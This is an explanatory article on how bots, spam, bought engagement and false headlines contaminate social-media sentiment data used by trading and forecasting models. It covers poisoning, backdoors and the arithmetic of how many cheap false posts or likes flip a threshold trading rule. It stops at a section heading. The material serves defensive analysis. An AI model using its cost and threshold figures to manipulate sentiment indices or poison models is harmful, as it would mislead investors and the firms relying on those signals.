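# Data poisoning through contaminated social media sentiment

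## How social media text becomes a model's input

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to make the model perform worse or behave as the attacker wants. Models that use the sentiment of social media posts are vulnerable because anyone can post. Trading firms, central banks and market regulators turn such posts into numbers and compare the numbers with share prices. Other researchers use posts in the same way to study public opinion and public health, but most of the evidence comes from finance. Contamination is a broader term for any false, automated, manipulated or mislabelled text in a model's data, whether or not someone put it there on purpose.

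Following a single post is the easiest way to see where contamination gets in. In an invented example, a Reddit user writes, "Horrible day for $GME. Still not selling." $GME is a cashtag, a dollar sign followed by a stock symbol, and refers to the retailer GameStop. The writer has lost money but plans to keep the stock.

### Collection and filtering

A program first has to find relevant posts, either by searching for keywords and cashtags or by copying everything from chosen forums and sorting it later. Kilian and Kleffmann (2026), in *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks*, merged two archives of r/WallStreetBets, the forum at the centre of the 2021 GameStop rally, and filtered one of them by stock symbol. This left 623,360 entries on three stocks, nearly all of them comments. Wagner and Metzler, in *When the crowd speaks*, a 2026 working paper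 of the European Central Bank, copied 8.49 million posts from fourteen forums and left out the comments. They first used matching rules to identify the company each post was about, but these were only partly reliable. For example, a rule that looks for a capital F will match the letter even when it doesn't refer to Ford Motor Company. They used a language model instead.

Collection is the widest entrance for contamination. A false post needs only the right cashtag, or the right forum, to land in the dataset.

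Platforms do some filtering of their own. Wagner and Metzler found through testing that r/WallStreetBets requires an account to have 50 points of "karma", Reddit's running tally of upvotes, to comment and 100 to start a thread. These thresholds keep out newly created accounts but do little to stop someone who buys an old one.

Researchers then filter the posts, and their methods vary. Kilian and Kleffmann used rules of thumb to delete entries that looked automated, and they deleted duplicates that shared a Reddit identifier. If fifty accounts post the same sentence, each copy has its own identifier, so all fifty stay unless the bot rules catch them. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter filter to news. It groups articles whose summaries are nearly identical in meaning and keeps one per group, so a story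 gains no weight through repetition. Wagner and Metzler filtered mainly by topic and certainty. They dropped posts that their language model judged off-topic or labelled with a stated confidence below 0.7, which left 4.16 million posts, just under half of the total. Discarding so many posts can also skew the data if they differ in mood from those kept.

### Three ways to score a post

Scoring gives each surviving post a sentiment score, a number or label for how positive or negative it is. The oldest method looks words up in a list. VADER, which C.J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert published in 2014 for social media text, has about 7,500 entries, each with an average rating from ten people on a scale from −4 to +4. Its documentation, PyPI's *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis*, gives "good" as 1.9, "great" as 3.1 and "horrible" as −2.5. Rules then adjust these values for negation, capital letters, exclamation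 marks and words such as "very". The program adds up the adjusted values and squeezes the sum x into the range from −1 to +1:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

Only "horrible" in the GameStop post is on the list, so "still not selling", the half of the post that a trader would care about, doesn't affect the score. This makes x −2.5 and the score −2.5 / √21.25, or about −0.54. Scores at or below −0.05 conventionally count as negative, so VADER classifies the post as clearly negative.

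A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. The best known in finance is FinBERT, a version of Google's language model BERT adapted to financial news. Nobody can work out its output by hand, as they can with VADER. Wagner and Metzler tried FinBERT first on Reddit posts and found that its labels were heavily skewed towards "neutral", especially when posts used irony, humour or emojis. It may well label the GameStop post neutral too.

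The newest method is to give the post to a large language model with written instructions. Kilian and Kleffmann told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that insults and capitals on the forum often express enthusiasm, and that holding a stock counts as bullish, meaning that the writer expects or wants the price to rise. They asked for separate scores for emotional tone, bullishness, sarcasm and relevance. With these instructions, the model should correctly score the example post as negative in tone and positive in bullishness.

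*Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) tested twelve sentiment scorers on 2,264 financial news sentences whose labels all the human annotators agreed on. Word lists got 54% to 64% right, compared with 73% to 92% for four small open language models and 92% to nearly 100% for finance classifiers. Several of the classifiers were trained on these same sentences, which inflates their scores. A fairer comparison is between FinBERT-Tone, a classifier not trained on them, at 91.7% and the language model Qwen 2.5 at 92.1%. Accuracy on slang and sarcasm is much less certain, because the test used cleanly written news and neither Reddit study checked its scores against a full set of human labels.

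A language model's labels also vary from run to run. Wagner and Metzler had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 label the same 73,669 posts ten more times, and 79.3% of the posts received the same sentiment label in all ten runs. Most changes were between neutral and one of the other labels. Only about 0.5% of comparisons with the original labels showed a switch between positive and negative. Some label noise, meaning wrong or unstable labels, is therefore present even without an attack.

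### Aggregation, prediction and retraining

Most forecasters combine a day's scores into a sentiment index, a single figure for the mood of many posts. *Social media sentiment* (2024), an analysis by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, calculates a stock's index as the number of positive messages minus the number of negative ones, divided by all messages. Wagner and Metzler give more weight to posts with more upvotes and comments. Attackers can therefore also move such an index by adding fake votes to genuine posts, without posting anything false.

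A forecasting model takes the sentiment index, often with past prices and trading volumes, and returns a prediction such as tomorrow's return. In some newer systems, a large language model reads the posts and market data directly, without an index, and outputs a decision to buy, sell or hold.

A false post that skewed one day's sentiment index may become training data for the next version of a model months later. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting*, recommend regular recalibration because the link between text and prices drifts. In their example, news of trades by the fund manager Cathie Wood seemed to go with rises in growth stocks before 2022, but the link weakened or reversed over the next two years. Retraining draws on stored posts, whose labels may come from human annotators, an older model's scores or later price changes.

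### Kinds of contamination

A false post can contaminate either a model's input or its training data. Input contamination means false or altered posts that a finished model reads when it makes a prediction. The model does not change, and the direct effect ends once the posts drop out of its input, so the attacker needs good timing. Training-data poisoning is deliberate contamination of the data a model learns from, and it changes the model. The effect lasts until someone retrains the model on better data, and it can include a backdoor, a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen word or phrase appears. However, the attacker has to wait and hope that the posts survive the filters and reach the training set with a useful label.

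Accidental noise includes sarcasm that a word list takes literally and a letter F mistaken for Ford's ticker. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of posts, but FinBERT's bias towards neutral does not, because it pushes every day's figure in the same direction. An attacker still has the advantage of choosing the stock, direction and moment.

### What an attacker can do

An ordinary attacker can write posts, repost them, vote and comment like any other user. With money, the attacker can do this on a larger scale and buy accounts with enough history to pass a karma threshold. The attacker does not control what happens to the posts afterwards.

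Many experiments grant the attacker more than this. The strongest assumption is that the attacker knows all of the model's internal parameters and can calculate which change of wording shifts the output most. A weaker one is that the attacker can submit text many times and see the outputs. These assumptions are plausible for some public systems, but less so for a private trading firm's. VADER's code and word list are public, and Wagner and Metzler published their prompts, formulas and a live dashboard of the index.

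It is harder to assume that an attacker controls the labels. In some poisoning experiments, the attacker adds a negative post to the training set already labeled "positive". On a social platform, an outsider writes the posts, but the model's operator labels them. The assumption is realistic if the operator downloads a public dataset that the attacker has edited, or pays annotators without checking their work. If an automatic scorer assigns the labels, the attacker may be able to get a wrong one through careful wording alone. If the labels are based on later price moves, the attacker would have to move the price to change them.

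Two measures recur in these experiments. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on ordinary, uncontaminated inputs. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that change the model's output in the way the study counts as success. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 200 negative posts, an attacker rewords all of them, and the classifier then labels 60 as positive. The attack success rate is 30%. It would be higher if the study also counted posts that changed to neutral, and it would change again if the study included posts that the model had mislabeled from the start. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare without their definitions. The two measures need to be read together because a poisoned model that keeps its clean accuracy will look normal to its operator in routine tests, however high the attack success rate.

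In finance, clean accuracy can mean how accurately a scorer identifies what a sentence means or how accurately a forecast predicts the price, and one is a poor guide to the other.

### What clean sentiment is worth

Measuring the damage from contamination requires knowing how useful the signal was beforehand. The data in the studies below is "clean" only in the sense that nobody added contamination for the research. It still contains any false or automated posts that the researchers' filters missed.

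The most recent regulatory evidence is ESMA's *Social media sentiment and retail trading behaviour* (October 2026), which examines private investors' own results. When sentiment was positive, these investors made gains and sold more than they bought. When opinions diverged, they made losses and bought more than they sold. ESMA suggests that people may be locking in gains early and missing later rises. The finding links sentiment to what investors do and earn, but it does not show that sentiment predicts prices. A rising price could well produce both the positive posts and the profitable sales.

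ESMA's 2024 analysis compared sentiment with prices for 580 large European stocks between 2019 and mid-2023. Positive sentiment was associated with higher returns relative to the market on the same day, and the association was about half as strong on the next day. From the second day on, it was no longer significant. The results do not account for trading costs.

Wagner and Metzler also find a small next-day effect. They express the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, in standard deviations from its average over the past year. A one-point rise in their Reddit index goes with an S&P 500 about 0.02 standard deviations higher the next day. The effect was 3.4 times as large during market declines as outside them, so false sentiment would probably matter most in a falling market. The effect was smaller for Bitcoin and not statistically significant for a basket of AI stocks.

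Bisharat and Hean tested twelve sentiment scorers on a sample of 221 earnings announcements. None had a significant association with next-day returns, although several tracked whether profits had beaten expectations. Kilian and Kleffmann measured how well Reddit sentiment separates days before a rise from other days, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model measured the posts' sentiment much more accurately than VADER but was almost no better at predicting direction. Its indices scored between 0.46 and 0.53, and VADER's between 0.48 and 0.57.

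Zhang and Zhang's review helps explain why. The same news can push prices up or down. Investors welcome strong job figures in a calm economy, but not when they fear higher interest rates. In one experiment the review describes, participants saw the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page before placing their bets. They were right 51.5% of the time, and about 45% of them lost money. Published results can also be inflated when the data used to predict a price move includes posts written after it, such as "TSLA tumbled". Trading costs reduce returns further. A cost of 0.1% a day cuts the annual return of a strategy that earns 0.3% a day from about 113% to 65%.

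By contrast, Kargarzadeh and colleagues report that a strategy for small US companies, built partly on news sentiment, still did well in 2025 after trading costs of 1%. The strategy was the best of many combinations over a single test year, and they conclude that the choice of stocks and portfolio method mattered at least as much as the sentiment model. It also used edited news, which people can't post to freely.

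The AMF, France's markets regulator, compared private investors' trades in the largest French stocks with posts on X between January and November 2024. Trading responded to the number of posts but did not appear to respond to their tone. The reaction was strongest among younger investors and customers of app-based brokers. If trading elsewhere also responds to the number of posts rather than their tone, a flood of false posts could affect human traders whatever its tone, and an index that measures only tone would miss it.

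Because the baseline is low, loss of accuracy is a poor measure of harm on its own. A forecaster that is right half the time has almost no accuracy to lose to random noise. But it still places trades, and an attacker who can choose the direction and timing of those trades can cost its owner money while barely changing the measured accuracy.

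## Bots, spam and false posts in the stream

Much of the contamination in posts about companies probably comes from people who want to sell something or collect followers and have never thought about sentiment models. Their posts enter the models' data along with everyone else's. Many of these people use bots, which are accounts run wholly or partly by software. Some bots are openly automated, such as those that post share prices. Inauthentic accounts misrepresent who or what runs them, and include covert bots, hijacked accounts and fake personas.

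Fan, Talavera and Tran (2019), in *Social media bots and stock markets*, listed the most frequent words in bot tweets that named large British companies. The words suggest that tweets about manufacturers and non-financial service companies were largely product adverts. Words relevant to the share price, such as "buy", "profit" and "target", were more typical of tweets about financial firms. A program that searches by company name collects the adverts too, although they contain no opinion about the company's shares.

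### Cheap stocks attached to famous ones

One kind of spam tweet puts the cashtag of a famous company, such as Apple or Amazon, next to those of a string of tiny companies, so anyone who searches for the famous stock also sees the obscure ones. Cresci, Lillo and colleagues (2018) named and measured the practice in *Cashtag piggybacking*. They collected about nine million tweets from May to September 2017, each with at least one of 6,689 cashtags from a list on Nasdaq's website. Many of the tweets also named companies that were not on the list, which brought the total to 30,032 companies. Of these, 76% traded over the counter, in a market with much looser requirements than the main exchanges.

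The researchers counted the tweets about each listed stock hour by hour and marked an hour as a peak if the count was more than ten standard deviations above the stock's average. They found 1,926 peaks. Retweets made up 60% of the tweets in these peaks, compared with 23% in the whole dataset, and the peak tweets mentioned more stocks on average.

The companies in peak tweets were less closely related than those in the dataset as a whole, so industry news didn't explain why their stocks appeared together. Chance didn't explain it either, because the companies in a single tweet differed more in market value than companies drawn at random. Among the over-the-counter stocks, smaller companies tended to get more mentions in the peaks than larger ones, the reverse of the pattern on the main exchanges.

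Cresci and colleagues then examined the 25,957 accounts that had posted or retweeted in the 100 largest peaks. They encoded each account's actions as a string of letters, like a DNA sequence, and flagged the 18,509 accounts (71%) whose strings were suspiciously similar. By May 2018, Twitter had suspended 9,490 of the 25,957 accounts (37%), and the researchers had flagged about 94% of those.

The 71% applies only to accounts behind the most extreme bursts, not to everyone who tweets about stocks. Accounts that join the same burst of retweets are also likely to look alike to a method that searches for similarity, so it may label some human users as bots. Twitter's suspensions give a more cautious estimate, although Twitter also suspends accounts for reasons other than automation.

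A piggybacking tweet enters the data for every stock it names. Apple has so many genuine posts that a few hundred spam tweets make little difference to its average sentiment. An obscure company has few genuine posts, so spam may make up most of a model's data about it.

### Coordinated promotion and bought engagement

Spam about cheap stocks can be part of a pump-and-dump, in which promoters buy a stock, talk up its price and sell to the people they have persuaded. LeCompte's *Pump-and-Dump via Twitter* summarises a 2017 study by Thomas Renault of over-the-counter stocks in very small companies, known as microcaps. On days when tweets about one of these stocks spiked, the stock returned 6.5% more than expected, then lost 2.5% over the next five days. The pattern fits a pump-and-dump, but traders who overreact to real news could produce a similar one.

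Promoters can rent a network of fake accounts instead of building one. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, tested this market for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga. Between September and November 2025 they used 28 fake accounts to publish 126 non-political posts on seven platforms, including X, TikTok and Facebook. They then bought about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views from commercial sellers, delivered by 30,011 fake accounts. They report a cost of €252 but give the same total for a separate test with adverts, so the exact cost is uncertain, though low either way. On X, €10 could buy 156,000 views, and a ready-made fake account cost about one euro cent.

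Five weeks after the purchases, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from about 13% in the 2024 test. X removed 82% and TikTok 4%. However, the sellers delivered about three-quarters of the orders within 72 hours, so a daily sentiment index could count much of the fake engagement before a platform acts.

The price of distorting Wagner and Metzler's engagement-weighted index is unknown, because it uses Reddit, which Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did not test.

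### Bots that write with language models

Older bots mostly repeated fixed messages, which made them easy to spot. A language model can word each account's posts differently at almost no cost. Yang and Menczer (2023) documented an early case of this in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. They found it because its operators were careless.

ChatGPT refuses some requests with a standard message that begins by identifying it as an AI language model. A bot that tweets ChatGPT's output without filtering it will post these refusals too. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" between October 2022 and April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 accounts that they checked by hand, 76% probably belonged to human users sharing ChatGPT's answers.

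During this check, they noticed that some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, two of which had names suggesting news about cryptocurrency or economics. They extracted all 1,140 accounts in the collection that linked to any of the three and named them the "fox8" botnet after one of the sites.

The accounts had stolen selfies, an average of 74 followers and a plausible mix of original tweets, replies and retweets. Most were more than seven years old, so a filter that rejects new accounts would have let them through. They mainly promoted cryptocurrency content. Their interactions with each other revealed them as a group. Each followed about 13 of the others, with much less variation than in a natural network, and a given pair was about twelve times as likely to exchange replies as a pair of other accounts that had posted the phrase. Software for detecting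 machine-written text could not reliably tell the accounts from human ones.

The search could only find operators who let refusals through and reused links, so it shows that such networks existed by early 2023 but not how common they were. Large-scale automation has continued. Fernandez (2026), in *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live*, reports that X removed 42,000 accounts in July 2026 for automating their replies with chatbots. X's head of product said most of them were posting about AI to gain followers and attract paid promotion.

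Bots have also changed where they post. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues include an analysis by Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, which compares bots from 2018 to 2023 with those from 2024 and 2025. It found that the older bots mainly boosted each other, while the newer ones more often use AI to write relevant comments under popular posts by real people. If the same happens on financial forums, comment datasets such as Kilian and Kleffmann's are more exposed to bot-written text.

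### Innocent noise

Ordinary users contaminate the data unintentionally when they are sarcastic, repost each other's jokes, or mention a company for reasons unrelated to its shares. *To the Moon* (2023), a study of collective trading and Twitter sentiment, analysed only the text of tweets and warns that memes and videos might have changed the sentiment it measured. For example, the caption "great day for my portfolio" means the opposite when it appears above a picture of a burning house.

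Unintentional noise may well be the larger problem by volume. Wagner and Metzler's filter for off-topic and uncertain posts removed a far larger share of their data than most estimates attribute to bots. Duplicates are also hard to judge, because fifty identical retweets may come from fifty investors who agree with the writer or from one person with fifty accounts.

### How much of the stream is inauthentic

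Nobody has a reliable count of inauthentic posts on any large platform. The published figures measure different things, and several come from organisations with a stake in the answer.

The most useful figure for stocks comes from Fan and colleagues, who collected 69.76 million tweets from August 2015 to July 2018 that named companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London. They kept the 55 companies that averaged at least 100 tweets a day. They treated an account's activity on a given day as suspicious if it posted more than ten tweets, posted at least five between midnight and 6 a.m., or repeated the same text three or more times. They counted an account as a bot if its activity was suspicious on more than half of its active days. By this rule, bots wrote about 97 of the 1,852 tweets that the average company received each day, or 5%. The rule would also count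 some very active people as bots and miss bots designed to stay below its thresholds.

An average of 5% can hide very large bursts. On 29 March 2017 the number of bot tweets containing the word "Barclays" jumped from 5 to 14,668, all of them negative. That was about eight times the total number of tweets an average company received in a day. A model that tolerates 5% contamination may still fail on a day like this.

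Estimates for Twitter as a whole are somewhat higher. *Machine Tweeting* (Chen, 2026) cites the company's own 2014 figure of 8.5% of monthly active users and a 2022 analysis that put bots at about 11%. Elon Musk commissioned the 2022 analysis while he was buying Twitter and arguing that the company had understated the problem. Both figures are shares of accounts, not posts, and a bot can post far more than a person.

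More recent numbers from X are counts without a total for comparison. *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026) reports that the company told British members of parliament it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam. X may have caught many of these accounts before anyone read their posts, so the figure is a better indication of the scale of the attempts than of the share that got through.

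In August 2026 X said it had investigated suspected Chinese influence operations and identified about 200,000 inauthentic accounts. About 200 of these, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy, with messages about electricity prices and cartoons of data-centre owners getting rich. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) notes that Musk, who owns X, has businesses that depend on data centres, which gives him an interest in how people see the opposition to them. Axios also found it unclear what action X would take. X's statement, quoted in Deseret News' *Chinese social media bots push anti data center talking points* (2026), adds only that X suspends accounts that break its authenticity rules. The news reports do not explain how X identified the accounts or linked them to China.

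The highest recent estimates of inauthentic activity come from Cyabra, a company that sells detection services, and concern politics, not finance. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that Cyabra classified 22% of 3,622 profiles as inauthentic in discussions of the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025. In the 2026 race for governor of Georgia, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026), it attributed up to one in four replies on X to inauthentic accounts at times such as debate week. Both figures are poor estimates for an ordinary day because they describe heated moments when manipulation was likely to be at its worst. But many of the posts that most influence a model that reacts to sudden changes in mood come from such moments.

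### Hijacked accounts and false headlines

A hijacked account is dangerous because its history and followers are genuine. In the best-known case, at about 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, intruders used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. AP staff and the White House quickly denied it, and Twitter suspended the account. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Bashar al-Assad's government, claimed responsibility.

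The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by about 1%. Cresci and colleagues put the loss in market value at $136 billion. Accounts of the speed range from seconds to several minutes, partly because some cover only the fall and others include the recovery. The fall began within about a minute of the tweet and lasted two or three minutes, ending at around 1:10 p.m. Prices had almost fully recovered by about 1:13 p.m., so the whole episode took about six minutes.

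Prices moved quickly enough to suggest that computers did much of the selling, but that doesn't show that those computers had read the tweet. Human traders saw it too, and once they began to sell, programs that follow only prices could have joined in. The tweet probably posed little risk to a daily sentiment index, because one post would hardly have changed it and the market recovered within minutes. The risk is greater for a program that trades on single headlines from trusted accounts.

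Two other cases often appear alongside this one, but the evidence about automated readers is weak in both. Cresci and colleagues write that the "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices, may have involved a trading system that misjudged information from the web. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) leaves open whether the trading programs had any access to social media. Cresci and colleagues also describe Cynk Technology, an unknown company whose market value briefly reached $6 billion in 2014. They attribute the rise to algorithms that detected fake online discussion, but they cite a news article rather than trading records.

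On 7 April 2025, a false headline spread on X without a hijacked account. Markets were falling after President Trump announced new tariffs, and accounts on X reported that his economic adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Hassett had actually said only that the president would decide, when asked about a pause in a television interview that morning. The business channel CNBC aired the headline, and Reuters repeated it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500, which had been down more than 4% earlier that morning, swung to a gain of more than 3%, then fell back after the White House called the report fake.

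The human role here is well documented because journalists carried the claim from social media into the professional news feeds that traders watch. Automated systems probably traded on it too, but nobody can tell from the size of the price move how many of them read the headline. Once Reuters had repeated the claim, a model that used only edited news could have picked it up as well. Two days later Trump announced a real 90-day pause for most countries, so anyone who checks stored posts by topic alone could easily mark the false headline as accurate.

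### Whether bot posts move prices

These episodes show that false news can move prices when people believe it comes from a trusted source. Ordinary bot activity is harder to interpret, because bots may react to price changes instead of causing them.

Fan and colleagues found that a company's shares tended to do better on days when tweets about it were more positive, whether people or bots had written them. The estimated effect of bot sentiment was about four-fifths that of human sentiment. More bot tweets were also associated with larger price swings and more trading. When bot tweets rose by 1%, trading volume was roughly 0.03% to 0.04% higher, with the higher figure on days when people were also tweeting more. At that rate, doubling the average company's 97 daily bot tweets would be associated with about 2% to 3% more trading.

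The evidence linking bots to returns is weaker than the evidence linking them to trading volume. In an earlier version of *Social media bots and stock markets*, Fan, Talavera and Tran (2018) used about 49 million tweets and found no significant effect of bots on daily returns, but a negative effect within the day that disappeared in 30 minutes. In the later version, they tried to rule out reverse causation by using only tweets from before the London market opened, since these can't be reactions to that day's trading. The links with volatility and volume remained, but few of the links with returns did. Overnight news could still have driven both the tweets and the trading.

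Bots seem to follow prices. Paydarzarnaghi and Rakowski (2026), in *Strategic bot activity in financial social media*, studied tweets about US stocks from 2019 to 2022 and found that bots concentrated on stocks that were already doing badly, especially after price falls and days of heavy selling. They conclude that bots make market stress worse. But a bot that arrives after a fall can't have caused that fall, so a simple correlation between bot tweets and bad returns will overstate the damage bots do.

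Two other studies use changes in how easily bots could operate. In a doctoral dissertation, Chen examined 8,779 tweets in which companies announced their quarterly earnings between 2008 and 2022. She used Botometer, a tool that rates how automated an account looks, to identify the bots that replied to, retweeted or quoted each announcement. She measured their potential reach by adding up the accounts they followed and the accounts that followed them. A rise of one standard deviation in this reach was associated with an extra return of about 0.26% over the three days around the tweet. Prices fell back by about 0.10% over the next four trading days.

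The effect appeared only when earnings had fallen short of expectations, and it was stronger when the company had presented its results favourably. Private investors did much of the buying. Attention from human users was also associated with a stronger initial reaction, but no reversal followed. Chen then looked at early 2019, when Twitter removed large numbers of suspicious accounts and restricted the software access that bots rely on. Both the initial rise and the later reversal became smaller. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation alone, because Twitter did not time its crackdown around any one company's earnings.

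Hanousek, Hanousek and Sokolov (2025), in *X Bots and Earnings Announcements*, studied failures of CAPTCHA, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Returns were abnormally low when the puzzles failed and bots could get in more easily, and abnormally high when the tools that bots use to solve the puzzles failed. They also found that bot activity predicted lasting disagreement among investors. Chen's study found an initial rise in prices instead, although both studies concern company accounts and earnings announcements. Bots can probably affect prices, but a forecaster cannot infer the direction from their presence alone.

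Chen's results also show that contamination doesn't require a false post. The companies wrote the original tweets, and the bots changed only how many people saw them. A filter that looks for false text would keep such tweets, and an index weighted by engagement would count them more heavily. A model trained on three-day returns might learn to treat the bots' attention as a positive signal and buy shortly before the price falls back.

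## How false posts shift an aggregate sentiment score

Most sentiment indices are averages, so simple arithmetic gives the effect of any number of false posts. Suppose a day's genuine posts have an average score of m. False posts make up a share e of all the posts, which is the contamination rate, and have an average score of b. The genuine posts make up the remaining 1 − e, and the index reads:

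index = (1 − e)m + eb

False posts shift the index by e(b − m), where e is the share of posts that are false, b is their average score, and m is the average score of the genuine posts. The shift grows with both the share of false posts and the gap between the two averages.

If 1,000 genuine posts average +0.10 on a scale from −1 to +1, their scores add up to 100. Adding 50 false posts at −1 lowers the sum to 50, and dividing by 1,050 posts gives an index of about +0.048. Adding 100 false posts instead, 9.1% of the new total of 1,100, lowers the index to zero. An attacker would need more posts if the index used VADER, because its scores never quite reach −1. Bringing the index to zero would take about 185 posts like the GameStop example, which scored −0.54.

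Many trading rules turn the index into a yes or a no, so even a small fall on a scale two points wide can change a decision. If a program buys whenever the index is above +0.05, the 50 posts that lower it from +0.10 to +0.048 prevent the purchase. Ten false posts are enough on a day when genuine posts average +0.06, compared with 239 when they average +0.30. An attacker who knows the threshold can wait for a day when genuine sentiment is already close to it.

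Qureshi and Zaman (2022), in *Social Media Engagement and Cryptocurrency Performance*, tested threshold rules of this kind on 48 cryptocurrencies, using engagement instead of sentiment. The simplest version of their measure divides the likes on all posts about a coin by the combined follower counts of the accounts that posted them. Their best short-term rule bought coins above a threshold that ranged from 0.000213 to 0.000289, depending on the investment date. If those accounts had one million followers combined, fewer than 300 likes would trigger a purchase. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which tracks the market for fake accounts, cites a price of €10 for 10,000 likes, so 300 would cost about 30 cents.

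### Means, trimmed means and medians

Statisticians measure an average's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can push the result arbitrarily far or, on a scale with fixed ends, all the way to one end. When values have no limit, a single one can move the mean by any amount, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the lowest and highest values, and trimming 10% from each end gives a breakdown point of 10%. The median, the middle value of the sorted list, has a breakdown point of 50%.

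Sentiment scores have fixed ends, which reverses the ranking of the mean and the median. The mean reaches −1 only if every post scores −1, whereas the median reaches it once false posts at −1 outnumber the genuine ones. But a shift of 0.05 can change a decision, so an attacker rarely needs to reach the end of the scale. A more useful comparison is how far each average moves when only a small share of posts are false.

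Suppose every false post scores lower than every genuine one. The false posts fill the bottom share e of the sorted list, and the median sits halfway up. The genuine posts between the two make up 1/2 − e of the whole list. As a share of the genuine posts alone, that is:

(1/2 − e) / (1 − e)

With 100 false posts among 1,100, this comes to 0.45. The index now reads the genuine posts' 45th percentile instead of their 50th.

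The size of that shift depends on how spread out the genuine scores are. *Assessing the Role of Social Bots During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found a standard deviation of 0.41 in the VADER scores of tweets from non-bot accounts. The table below assumes a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4.

| False posts at −1, added to 1,000 genuine posts | Mean | Trimmed mean (10% off each end) | Median |
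|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.100 | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| 50 | +0.048 | +0.066 | +0.075 |
| 100 | 0.000 | +0.027 | +0.050 |
| 300 | −0.154 | −0.161 | −0.054 |

With 100 false posts, the median moves half as far as the mean. The trimmed mean does less well because it removes the same number of posts from each end. It discards all 100 false posts and the ten most negative genuine ones, but also the 110 most positive genuine posts. With 300 false posts, it removes only 130 of them, along with the 130 most positive genuine posts, and does slightly worse than the plain mean.

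The median's advantage mostly disappears when a scorer gives each post one of a few labels. Mozetič, Gabrovšek and Kralj Novak (2018), in *Forex trading and Twitter*, sorted tweets about the euro and the dollar into buy, hold and sell. *To the Moon* reduced VADER's scores to −1, 0 and +1. Suppose 300 of 1,000 genuine posts are positive, 500 neutral and 200 negative. The mean is +0.10 and the median is 0. An attacker would have to add 601 negative posts to move the median to −1, but the median would be 0 on almost every ordinary day, so it would be of little use to a forecaster.

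When posts are labelled only +1 or −1, the median is the majority label. If 550 genuine posts are positive and 450 negative, the mean is +0.10 and the median is +1. Adding 101 negative posts flips the median to −1, while the mean falls only to about zero. For labelled data, a forecaster gains more from changing how much each post or account counts than from using the median.

### Weighting, account caps and merged duplicates

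In the original example every post counts equally, so the attacker only has to write 100 posts. Other ways of counting change what the attacker needs. The next table assumes 1,000 genuine posts, all different, each with nine likes and each from a different account with 500 followers. The attacker posts one message 100 times from five accounts with 74 followers each, the average in the fox8 botnet, and gets no likes.

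| How the index counts posts | Index after the 100 copies | What would bring it to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Every post counts once | 0.000 | 100 posts |
| Weighted by followers | +0.084 | One post from an account with 50,000 followers |
| Weighted by likes plus one | +0.089 | One post with 999 likes |
| One vote per account | +0.095 | 100 accounts |
| Near-identical posts merged | +0.099 | 100 differently worded posts |

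All four alternatives weaken this simple attack, but the two weighted indices are more vulnerable to a better-planned one. Weighting by followers lets a single hijacked account with many followers outweigh a large botnet. Weighting by likes lets an attacker replace 100 posts with one post and about €1 of bought likes, at the price cited above. Because likes have no upper limit, one post with enough likes can bring the index close to −1 on its own, so the breakdown point is effectively zero again.

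Compressing the weights reduces the influence of heavily liked posts. If a post's weight is 1 + ln(1 + likes), a post with 1,000 likes counts only about 2.4 times as much as one with nine, and the attacker needs 42 such posts. The cost of the likes rises to about €42, which is still low, but 42 heavily liked posts are easier to notice than one.

Qureshi and Zaman divide engagement by follower counts, so a large account gains no automatic advantage. Bought likes then stand out because they raise engagement without adding followers. One coin, krypto, had a coefficient of 0.0167, almost ten times the next highest. The researchers suspect bots but could not confirm this, and they suggest treating any coefficient above 0.001 as possible manipulation. An attacker who knows the thresholds for buying and for suspicion can still aim for a coefficient between them.

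The number of posts also acts as a weight when an index pools posts from several days or companies. Suppose genuine posts average +0.10 on each of five days, with 1,000 posts a day, and 10,000 false posts scored −1 arrive on one of those days. Pooling the week's posts gives −0.63. Averaging the five daily scores gives −0.10, because the bad day counts for only a fifth of the result. *To the Moon* limited the effect of bursts by collecting at most 100 tweets per stock every 15 minutes. This prevents a short burst from dominating the whole day's score, although false tweets could still take all 100 places in the 15-minute period when they arrive.

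Weighting companies equally has the opposite weakness, because a few false posts can distort the score of a little-discussed company. LeCompte, in *Distilling Social Media to Trade the Stock Market*, summarises a 2025 paper by Anthony Cookson and colleagues, who built daily indices for 1,500 stocks and required at least ten posts a day on StockTwits, a social network for investors. If ten genuine posts average +0.10, one false post at −1 lowers that company's index to zero.

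### The price of more accounts and more wording

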